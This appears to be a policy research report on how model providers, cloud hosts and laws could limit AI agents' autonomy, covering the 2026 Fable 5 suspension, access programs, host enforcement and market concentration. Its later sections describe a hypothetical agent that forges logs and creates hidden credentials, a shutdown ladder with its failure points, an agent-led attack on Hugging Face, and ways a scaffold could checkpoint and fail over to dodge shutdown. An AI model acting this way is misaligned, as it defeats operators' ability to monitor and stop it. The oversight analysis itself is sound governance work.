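A provider can decide in advance who may use a model, instead of judging each request. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber reviews people and organizations that want models with fewer restrictions for security work. An approval under its Daybreak Blue program covers only a specific person or service, using a specific model and product for a specific project. More specialized models, under Daybreak Red, require a separate approval. Customers of GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI puts in its highest category of cybersecurity risk, must also list the network addresses they will send requests from.

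Anthropic runs a similar program, Project Glasswing, for its Mythos models. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that institutions in about 15 countries eventually gained access through it. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the next version, Mythos 5.1, was still limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

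Approval programs screen customers much more closely than they screen what those customers' agents do. OpenAI states that Trusted Access does not configure a customer's tools or set the scope of the customer's work. A provider could add terms governing how agents are used, for example by reserving runs longer than eight hours for customers who have shown how they supervise their agents. It would then rely on customers' honesty, or on occasional audits, for any supervision it cannot see through the API.

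A provider can suspend the account of a customer who breaks the rules. Under OpenAI's cybersecurity policy, customers can temporarily lose access to the affected models if suspicious activity passes a certain threshold. They can contact support if they need access back before a seven-day period ends. If a business attaches an identifier to each of its users, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise the whole organization may lose access, including people who did nothing wrong.

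A permanent ban is harsher than a suspension, and Anthropic used bans against the 2025 espionage group. Suspensions and bans stop every agent that depends on the account, whatever it is doing. They work best against customers with something to lose, such as a company with a verified identity and a large contract, and less well against someone who can easily open another account.

### How Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5

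Withdrawing a model is the harshest measure because it stops every agent that uses it, supervised or not. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only selected Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5.

On the evening of June 11, Amazon told government officials that its researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning. An Anthropic source said that at 1 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving further details.

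Anthropic did not do so by that deadline. At 5:21 p.m., it received an export-control directive barring every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would disable the models for all customers.

The programmer Simon Willison recorded when the suspension took effect. He ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*). The script received a reply at 9:57 p.m. and an error at 9:59 p.m., about four hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic received the directive. The error message included an instruction to use Opus 4.8.

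The directive did not apply to American citizens, but they lost access too. Anthropic explained that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The company could identify accounts, but not the nationality of everyone using them. A rule about human supervision would create the same problem. If a provider can't tell which agents have a person watching, it can either accept the customer's word or stop every agent.

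The withdrawal also affected customers who had bought access elsewhere. On June 12, GitHub (2026) announced that it had suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, including in code editors, mobile apps, the command line and a cloud-based agent. Other Claude models remained available.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig also advised companies to search for less obvious uses. An internal tool or autonomous agent might call the model on behalf of a foreign employee, even if the employee never logged in to Claude. The firm recommended checking model names, routing rules and fallback settings, then disabling or redirecting any affected connection.

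Redirecting requests to another model was often enough to keep an agent running. In *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, Cosmic, a content-management software company, reminded customers that agents and workflows automatically rerouted to Opus 4.8 would stay on that older model unless someone switched them back. So the suspension removed a model from many agent loops without necessarily stopping them. To stop an agent altogether, Anthropic would have had to refuse the customer's requests to all its models, and even then the customer could have gone to another company.

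Some customers looked elsewhere. The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026) described open-weight coding models from Cohere, Moonshot and Zhipu as an "instant second source" for businesses. Traffic on OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many companies' models, suggests a modest shift. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of June 9 to 17.7% the following week, but total traffic grew, so its volume fell only from about 6.0 trillion tokens to 5.7 trillion. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from the suspension. Gordon also reports that Chinese companies already supplied the four most-used models on OpenRouter in the week of the suspension.

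Anthropic objected to the order because, in its tests, several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously and could have fixed it or paused access to avoid the order.

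The government let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the export controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's services on July 1, 19 days after the suspension, and to the large cloud platforms soon afterward. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

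Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, share information about serious misuse quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also trained a classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It acknowledged that the classifier would interrupt ordinary coding and debugging more often. Soon after the model returned, some users complained that it had become more restrictive, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

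These changes concerned dangerous abilities and government access. Anthropic did not announce any new limits on how long a customer's agent could run or any new requirements for how closely someone had to supervise it.

The suspension shows how much leverage a provider has over a model that it keeps on servers it controls. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a skeptic, the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who pointed out that earlier attempts to control software exports, such as the restrictions on encryption in the 1990s, had generally failed. But people could copy encryption software and carry it across a border, whereas Fable 5's customers could only send requests to the model and had no copy to use once Anthropic stopped answering.

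### Approving GPT-5.6's first customers

Two weeks later, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 before its general release, after the White House's cybersecurity and science offices asked it to limit the model to a small group of partners while the government developed a testing system. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the U.S. government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

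Accounts differ on how much control the government had. Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government would approve access customer by customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. In its public statement, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The company told Roytburg and Nolan (2026) that it supplied names and the government gave feedback, according to their article *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned Altman not to proceed without approval from more agencies.

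The preview began on June 26. OpenAI planned to admit 20 partners, some of them through Amazon's Bedrock platform, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quartz (2026). The public release followed on July 9. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the government but did not say what they were, as reported by Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*

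The 13-day preview shows that a provider can admit 20 organizations one at a time, even when some connect through a cloud company. Reviewing every small business and individual who uses a public API would be a much larger task, and OpenAI said it did not want case-by-case admission to become permanent.

Approving the customers also did not limit their agents. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 with an "ultra" mode that speeds up complex work by handing parts of it to other agents. An approved partner could therefore use a more autonomous system than before, while everyone else had to wait.

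### Subscriptions in other companies' agent programs

A dispute over prices shows another kind of leverage. Anthropic sells Claude subscriptions with usage limits, and it sells API access by the token. Some subscribers use their plans to run other companies' agent programs. This can save money for someone who runs an agent all day, but it can be expensive for Anthropic.

In 2026, Anthropic moved to restrict this use and announced changes affecting its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents with Claude, but paused the changes on June 15. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* says that the toolkit, other companies' apps and `claude -p`, a command that runs Claude Code from a script, still draw on a subscriber's ordinary limits. It says that nothing has changed "for now", so the changes may still take effect later.

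In October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans. Subscribers can spend the credits on agents that use an API key, and can still run the toolkit on their subscription.

Anthropic can treat subscribers and API customers differently because they identify themselves in different ways. It could make agents more expensive, or push them toward the API, without reading what they do. But even if Anthropic had gone ahead, a customer willing to pay by the token could have run the same scaffold through the API, just as autonomously and with no more supervision. The higher price might have discouraged some long runs, including closely supervised ones.

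In 2026, providers showed that they could withdraw a model quickly, choose its first users and change the prices of different kinds of access. None of them had to distinguish a supervised agent from an unsupervised one on the same account, which a restriction on unsupervised agents alone would require.

### What the law requires

The main AI laws in the European Union, California and New York require large model companies to manage serious risks, but none specifically requires a limit on how autonomously customers' agents may act.

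The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. It places extra duties on providers of the most powerful models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is one of these. Article 55 sets out the extra duties, which the software company Zylon summarizes as model evaluation, adversarial testing, risk mitigation, reporting of serious incidents and cybersecurity.

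The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. The code's safety chapter requires signatories to assess the risk that people could lose control of a model. Its examples of safeguards include filtering inputs and outputs, training a model to refuse certain requests, limiting API access to vetted users, and providing tools for identifying agents and monitoring incidents. Providers already use very similar measures, but the code lets each company choose among them.

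The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission could use this power to seek something like the June suspension, but the power does not create a standing rule about how long agents may run.

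The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. That duty falls mainly on the company that builds the system and the organization that uses it. If a business builds a hiring agent on Claude, Anthropic does not become responsible for supervising each decision just because it supplied the model.

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, release information about new models, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

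SB 53 addresses autonomy indirectly, through its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition includes a model that carries out a cyberattack or commits certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, and one that evades the control of its developer or user. But the harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The developer must explain how it assesses and reduces such risks, but can decide whether that requires restricting customers' agents.

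Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and after amendments in 2026 it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It follows California's approach in requiring a published safety plan and incident reports, but it sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The legislature's original version would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that prohibition.

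California's law could still make a voluntary restriction binding, because it requires developers to follow the safety plans they publish. If a company wrote into its plan that no customer's agent may run for more than eight hours without a verified confirmation, the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. The company could avoid that risk by leaving the promise out of its plan.

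## How far can a hosting provider restrict an agent?

A hosting provider can switch off any machine it rents out, which stops every program on it. Using this power to restrict an agent's autonomy is harder, because the host usually can't tell which of its machines run agent loops, and an operator who loses one server can restart the scaffold at another company within minutes. Hosts have more control over agents that need a lot of hardware, such as those that rent many servers or run their own copy of a large model.

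### The case for regulating through hosts

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies that rent out computing power should help governments enforce AI rules. Regulators otherwise depend heavily on what AI developers report about themselves, and developers have growing incentives to hide bad results. A host is often a separate company that already bills the developer and controls the hardware. Governments use private companies this way in other industries. Airlines must check passengers' identities and sometimes deny boarding, and banks must keep records and stop illicit transfers.

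The paper gives hosts four roles. The first is security, both protecting models and data from theft and defending large AI services against attack. The second is record keeping, mainly of who used how much computing power. The third is verification, which includes checking customers' identities and some basic facts about their work, such as whether a model that needs a license has one. The fourth is enforcement. For example, a host could refuse to run an unlicensed model or disable an AI system that spreads like a computer worm.

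Heim and colleagues think hosts could do much of this with information they already have. Billing records and basic hardware measurements are probably enough to distinguish training from inference and to estimate how much computation a customer used. To find out what data a model learned from or whether its developer ran a particular safety test, the host would need the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing could eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

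The scheme is designed for very large workloads, costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so few customers would be regulated. It excludes services that sell access to ready-made models, although Heim and colleagues note that the same four roles could help if governments wanted to regulate those too. They present the scheme as an addition to rules for AI developers, not a replacement.

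### What carries over to a small server

Hosting a scaffold costs far less than a $10 million workload. That money would pay for the scaffold's $6-a-month server for about 1.7 million months. A spending threshold low enough to include the scaffold would also include nearly every small website, so a host can't find agents by looking for its biggest customers.

A hosting provider also can't verify the type of work a customer is running, because an agent's scaffold leaves the processor almost idle and encrypts its traffic. The provider could ask customers to declare their agents, but it would have no good way to find the ones who didn't.

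Identity checks and records remain useful after something goes wrong. If an agent attacks a company, the victim's logs may contain the network address the attack came from. Investigators can use that address to find the host, then use the host's records to find the customer. The host's security is also modestly useful, since a scaffold's server usually holds the keys to its owner's model account, and an intruder could steal them.

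Enforcement carries over best because a host can switch off a small machine as easily as a large one, but somebody has to tell the host which machine it is. Victims can sometimes do this before anyone else knows what happened. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) dates the attack on Hugging Face to July 11, 2026, ten days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

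Relying on victims to report violations works much less well for an autonomy restriction. An agent that edits its owner's code for nine hours breaks an eight-hour limit without giving anyone a reason to complain.

### Quotas, blocks and suspensions

The least restrictive measure is a quota on the number or size of machines an account can rent. Cloud companies already use quotas to limit fraud and manage scarce hardware. A quota has no effect on a scaffold that stays on one small server, but it can stop an agent from renting hundreds more. Most customers wouldn't notice it, though a fast-growing business might have to ask for an increase.

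A spending cap works similarly but is less precise, because an account's bill also includes storage, databases and other services. If the host enforces the cap by shutting down services, it may take a customer's website offline because of something an agent bought.

Hosts can also block network destinations. A host that blocked connections to OpenAI's API would stop any scaffold that called it directly, along with any customer-service chatbot or translation tool on the same servers that did the same. The agent's operator could get around the block by sending requests through an intermediary. Disconnecting a single machine from the internet is more selective, and it stops the agent from reaching an outside model while leaving the machine's disk intact for investigators.

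Agents that manage cloud resources need credentials, which are keys that let software rent machines or read stored files. If each agent has its own key, the host can revoke that key without disturbing anything else. But if an agent shares a key with the customer's other software, revoking it may break that software too. Revoking a key also doesn't switch off machines the agent has already rented.

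A hosting provider can suspend a machine, which stops everything on it, or an account, which stops everything the customer runs with that host. Neither measure lets the host count turns of the agent loop or check that a person approved them. The host could only approximate an eight-hour limit on agents by shutting down servers after eight hours, which would make those servers useless for hosting websites.

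### An agent's $6,531 cloud bill

A mishap in May 2026 shows which kinds of agent behavior a host can limit. An operator gave an agent full access to an Amazon Web Services account and asked it to index DN42, a hobby network whose members practice running internet infrastructure. Lan Tian (2026) recorded the episode from the members' side in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. On May 9, the agent asked the network's administrators to register it. It said that its instructions didn't allow it to write code in their repositories and that its Amazon key would expire the following week. Some members were wary because indexing the network would involve probing their machines to find out what services they ran.

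According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent rented five servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus other equipment, to scan the network at 20 gigabits per second. It then ran its setup template several more times, duplicating all of it. The operator noticed a day later, when Amazon charged their card $6,531.30. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the online community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

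A spending cap might not have helped much. Amazon's billing data, which its budget tool also uses, can be up to 24 hours old, so a cap may take effect only after the money is spent. Amazon's activity log records an order for a new server within minutes. Tobias Schmidt, a consultant who works with Amazon's cloud, therefore recommends blocking expensive types of machine in advance and setting an alert for large orders. InfoQ also recommends giving each agent a separate account and credentials that expire quickly.

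Customers have to set up these protections themselves, and a careless operator probably won't. A host could make them the default. For example, it could require a person to confirm, on a separate device as in the scheme described earlier, any order that takes an account above 50 processors. In the DN42 case, the second server would have triggered this check. The host would not need to know whether an agent was placing the order. But many businesses use ordinary software to rent extra servers when their websites get busy, and they would need an exemption or a higher limit.

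The DN42 case suggests that a host is a good place to enforce a ban on agents renting more computers without approval, though it is only one incident and its main victim was the operator. The host receives the order itself, while a model API provider would have to recognize it in the text of a command. But this check would have missed the agent if it had chosen the $5 server and worked unattended for a month.

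### Six ways to stop an escaped system

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) consider a more serious problem, an AI system that has escaped the control of the organization using it. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, published by Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, they conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could legally cut off the system's electricity fast enough to stop it. They treat a power cut as the last of six escalating responses.

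| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer, or the organization using the system | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily or revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on hardware the developer doesn't control |
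| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, internet exchanges, colocation operators | Many companies must act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Cut off grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

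Hosts can act at the second, fourth and fifth rungs. What they can do depends on what they rent out. A cloud provider can suspend one virtual server, but a colocation operator, which rents space and power to customers who own their machines, may only be able to disconnect or power down the equipment.

Colgan and colleagues illustrate why the later rungs matter with a hypothetical mid-sized company that licenses a closed model and adapts it for commercial cyber operations. The company runs the model in rented data center space, and the license gives the developer no control over the deployed model. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, creates extra credentials for itself and sends the company false logs. The developer can't shut down the model and the company doesn't know anything is wrong, but the data center operator could still turn off the machines.

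The scenario is invented, but the report cites signs from testing that agents may be able to evade monitoring and have obtained credentials their operators didn't know about. It also warns that the rungs may not fail independently, because a capable system could deceive the people responsible for several of them at once.

A cooperative data center operator is much more useful in this scenario than a power company. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. The operator controls both the backup power and access to the machines. If the operator refuses to act, Colgan and colleagues expect that the realistic option would be going to court, which could take too long if the agent is still breaking into hospitals.

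Finding the right building could be difficult too. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run one are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train one. This weakens the approach of Heim and colleagues, which depends on watching a few very large customers. A scaffold that calls a model elsewhere could run in almost any building with an internet connection.

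AI companies are working on faster responses of their own. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), strong AI systems run across many computers, so turning off one machine won't stop them. Companies are therefore combining tools that detect suspicious behavior, stop agents and shut down the resources they use. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it wanted "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Such procedures could speed up the first three rungs, but they would not work on a copy of a model running on someone else's hardware.

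The ladder also has limits as a guide to autonomy restrictions. Colgan and colleagues exclude misuse by a human operator and acknowledge that cutting power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move faster than officials can find it and issue an order. Most agents that break an autonomy restriction would have an owner who wants them to continue and can move them elsewhere.

### What it costs to move

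Moving a scaffold is quick and cheap. Even at the end of the 200-turn job, the agent's history is about 0.8 MB of text, which an ordinary connection can transfer in less than a second. A new server takes a few minutes to set up and costs $6 a month. The prompt cache is on the model API provider's servers, so the agent can keep using it after the move unless it expires while the agent is offline.

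An operator can prepare for a shutdown by saving the agent's history somewhere else after every turn. The agent would then lose at most one turn of work. A second server at another host could take over automatically when the first stops responding, as backup servers for websites already do.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were similarly scattered. In a statement quoted by Scientific American, the company described thousands of actions across "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes", directed by control software that could move itself.

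Some agents are much harder to move to another host. A bank's agent may depend on databases, internal networks and access permissions that exist only in one provider's cloud, and rebuilding them elsewhere could take months. But a bank is also more likely to follow a restriction anyway. Host-level rules therefore put more pressure on established businesses than on individuals who can open a new account elsewhere and move a small scaffold to it.

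The main obstacle for an operator moving a large model is finding another host with enough suitable GPUs, which are expensive and often scarce. Copying the files is relatively quick, at about 13 minutes for a 100 GB model over a one-gigabit connection.

Larger operations are harder to move. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an AI deployment using hundreds of megawatts can't easily move with its software, because it needs land, cooling, transformers and permits. This is a good argument for controlling services with millions of users, but it applies much less to one copy of a model serving one agent, which needs a small fraction of that hardware.

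### What a host can stop that a model company can't

A hosting provider can stop a scaffold that switches between model API providers to stay under each one's time limit. If the scaffold runs on a single rented server, the host can end the loop by shutting down that server, whichever model the scaffold would have called next.

A host that rents out GPUs can also stop a model that no longer depends on its developer. The model might be open-weight, stolen or licensed to another company, as in the scenario from Colgan and colleagues. An agent running on such a model sends no requests to the developer, so the developer can't stop it by refusing them.

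Hosts can also stop work that is already under way. If a model API provider had refused the DN42 agent's next request, the agent would have stopped making decisions, but the servers it had rented would have kept running and adding to the bill. Amazon could have shut them all down, including the duplicates. A network scan or large download that a scaffold had started would also continue after the API provider refused further requests.

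In each case, the host must first know which machine to stop. A model API provider can sometimes help by telling the host which network address an agent's requests came from. This wouldn't work for an agent that runs its own copy of a model or hides its address behind an intermediary, so the host would again have to rely on victims, investigators or its own records of GPU use.

### American rules for cloud companies

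Recent bills in Congress about agents mostly concern the organizations that use them and the companies that make them. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), an Axios story reposted by Congressman Mike Lawler's office, describes three. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Lawler and Josh Gottheimer, would have a federal agency write standards for keeping an inventory of agents and tamper-proof logs of their actions. The standards would be voluntary for most organizations. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would create independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents. Another, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. As the story describes them, none of the three bills gives hosting providers a specific duty to stop agents.

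In January 2024, the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when those customers train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal was based on two executive orders. President Trump revoked the more recent one, which covered AI training, in January 2025.

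The proposal has not advanced much since. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists it as proposed, based on a copy from March 2025. In spring 2026, VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, an article by a company that sells identity checks, still described the final rule as forthcoming. Cloud companies would have a year to comply after the final rule is published.

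Even a final rule would do little to restrict agents. It would help investigators connect a foreign customer's server to a real person, but it would not limit what the customer's software does or require identity checks for Americans. Heim and colleagues suggested extending the records only to those domestic customers who use enough computing power for the most advanced AI.

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company can often rent the same chips over the internet because the Commerce Department doesn't treat cloud services as exports. The Remote Access Security Act would let the department regulate that access under export controls. The House passed the act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

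The Remote Access Security Act is meant to close a gap in the rules on cloud computing, but the House version could also strengthen the government's power over model API providers. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that the Senate version covers only rented computing infrastructure, used by customers from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The House version appears to include software that people use over the internet, which could give the government clear authority over access to American AI models. IAPS notes that the legal basis for applying the June order on Fable 5 to remote use was unclear.

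Neither version seems likely to affect many scaffolds. The sponsors want to control advanced chips, but a scaffold that calls a model hosted elsewhere can run on a cheap server that has no such chips.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. At the end of July, it still awaited a Senate vote, and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) suggested that Congress might add it to the annual defense bill. *Tech* (2026), a news item from Senator Banks's office earlier that month, named three other chip bills that senators expected to include, but did not mention this one. Congress had not passed the defense bill by November 17, when Tiahrt's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) urged members to leave chip restrictions out of it. If the Remote Access Security Act does not become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

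## How concentrated is each market, and where do the two overlap?

One investor estimates that three companies receive about 95% of what businesses spend on model APIs. The three largest cloud companies receive 61% of spending on rented computing, but many agents use none of them, because a scaffold can run almost anywhere. The two markets overlap because Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out servers, sell other companies' models and have invested in model companies.

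### Which models do agent products use?

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 agent products as they stood at the end of 2025. They used language models to search for candidates and screened the 95 they found against a list of requirements.

To qualify, an agent had to work with little oversight, make at least three tool calls on its own, change things on a computer and handle many kinds of task. The public had to be able to use it without programming skills. It also had to be important, which meant having at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to certain industry groups. The resulting list has 12 chat applications, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, 5 browser agents, such as Perplexity's Comet, and 13 business platforms, such as Microsoft Copilot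 Studio.

Nearly all of the 30 products rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, support only OpenAI's models. Nine products let users choose among several companies' models, which makes switching providers easier, although a switch from GPT to Claude stays within the same three families.

The main exceptions are Chinese developers, which run their own models. Five of the 30 products come from companies incorporated in China. If those five use only Chinese models, at most 25 products, or 83%, depend on the three American families, so "nearly all" is a little strong. The Index also counts each product once, regardless of how many users it has.

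The Index's omissions matter more for a restriction. Staufer and colleagues excluded tools that companies build for internal use, toolkits for programmers and agents that serve a single field, such as legal analysis. GitHub Copilot is missing because it only writes code, and agents built by hobbyists are missing too. The owner of a home-made agent can usually change its model by editing a setting, while a HubSpot customer has to wait for HubSpot to offer another one. The Index is therefore good evidence about mainstream products, but it probably overstates how many of the world's agents depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini.

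### Who gets the money?

Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what enterprises spent on model APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Economists often summarize such figures with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share:

40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770

The other 12% of the market would add at most 144 points, if a single company held all of it. A monopoly scores 10,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

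The market has become more concentrated since then. In Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, published in November, Anthropic's share is 55%, OpenAI's 31% and Google's 9%:

55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its figures need some checking. Its 2026 report draws on a survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers, according to an article in China's *National Business Daily* (岳, 2026, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*). We can learn little from that sample about hobbyists, very small firms or businesses outside the United States.

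a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* gives a different ranking. The venture firm surveyed chief information officers, who were still forecasting their 2026 spending, and put OpenAI's share of enterprise model spending at about 56%. It found that 78% of them used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's. But a16z has invested in OpenAI, so each firm's survey has its own investment in first place.

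A third survey, by the news outlet VentureBeat, covers agents directly. In *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, Marshall (2026) reports that of 162 enterprises that named a main platform for building and running agents in August, 33% chose OpenAI's, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's. Almost a third chose other platforms. However, the question was about the software that coordinates an agent, and some of that software can call another company's models.

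The leading company differs between these surveys, but the same three stand out in each. Their order hardly matters for a rule restricting autonomy, because the rule would presumably bind all three.

### Spending, tokens or agents?

Measuring market share by spending gives expensive models more weight than cheap ones. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* describes Anthropic as leading its competitors in revenue in July 2026 while charging more and handling a lower volume. By contrast, open-weight models in Menlo's survey account for 19% of the tokens that American enterprises use but only 4% of their spending.

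The average prices in 岳's article explain the difference. Open-weight models cost $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones about $0.70. Of every 100 million tokens, businesses send 19 million to open-weight models, which costs $2.47, and 81 million to closed models, which costs about $56.70. Open-weight models therefore account for about 4% of the bill (2.47 / 59.17).

Agents' share of usage also depends on the unit of measurement. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers traffic on the company's own service, where customers tend to shop around among models. In November, API keys that behaved like agents accounted for 79% of tokens, 54% of spending and 21% of requests. The token share is high because agents keep resending their history. In October, an agentic request averaged 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as a human request.

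OpenRouter classifies keys using seven signals, including how often they call tools and how quickly one request follows another. The median gap between requests was 8.5 seconds for agentic keys and 47 seconds for human ones. OpenRouter acknowledges that a person could be closely supervising the activity on a key it labels agentic. The number of agents also cannot be determined from the number of keys, since one key can serve a single agent or thousands.

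Autonomy restrictions apply to agent loops, so the most relevant market share is the percentage of loops that call a company's models. No public source measures this, and spending can be a poor substitute. Suppose 30 agents run on closed models and 70 on open-weight models, and each uses a million tokens. At the average prices above, closed models would account for $21.00 of the $30.10 spent, or about 70%, but their makers could restrict only 30% of the agents.

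Counting every loop equally also has a problem, because some agents can do much more harm than others. A cheap model that sorts email all day counts as one loop, and so does the strongest available model working its way through a company's network. If a restriction is meant mainly for the most capable agents, spending is a reasonable rough guide, because customers pay high prices largely for capability. If it is meant to cover every unattended agent, the spending figures greatly overstate its reach.

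### Where do scaffolds run?

Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group data reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon Web Services (AWS) had 26% of that spending, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, and Oracle and Alibaba 4% each. Adding the squared market shares of every company Haranas lists gives a concentration index of about 1,360, a third of the current figure for model APIs.

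Even that overstates how many agents the big clouds could restrict. Most cloud spending comes from large customers paying for databases, storage and GPUs, while a scaffold needs only a $6-a-month server. Neither DigitalOcean nor Hetzner, the two inexpensive hosts, is among the 21 companies that Haranas lists. A million scaffolds on $6 servers would cost $18 million a quarter, or about 0.01% of the market.

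Many programs don't run in a cloud. The research firm Omdia estimated that 36% of all computing workloads ran in the cloud in 2025 and another 36% on companies' own premises, according to TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3*. Amazon, Microsoft and Google received 63% of cloud spending at the time. If their share of cloud workloads was similar, they ran about 23% of all workloads (0.63 × 0.36). This estimate is rough, and agents may be distributed differently from other software.

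There seems to be no published count of where agents run, but the AI Agent Index contains some hints. ChatGPT Agent works in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, and the business platforms generally run in the cloud. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex usually run on the user's own machine. Six of the index's 30 products visit websites through home or local network addresses and identify themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Blocking the addresses of large data centers would therefore miss some popular agents, as well as most home-made ones.

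### Who controls Claude on Bedrock, Foundry and Vertex AI?

Amazon, Microsoft and Google each let customers buy several companies' models on their ordinary cloud bill. Amazon does this through Bedrock, Microsoft through Foundry, and Google through the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which has absorbed its Vertex AI service. All three sell Claude, but they divide control over it in different ways.

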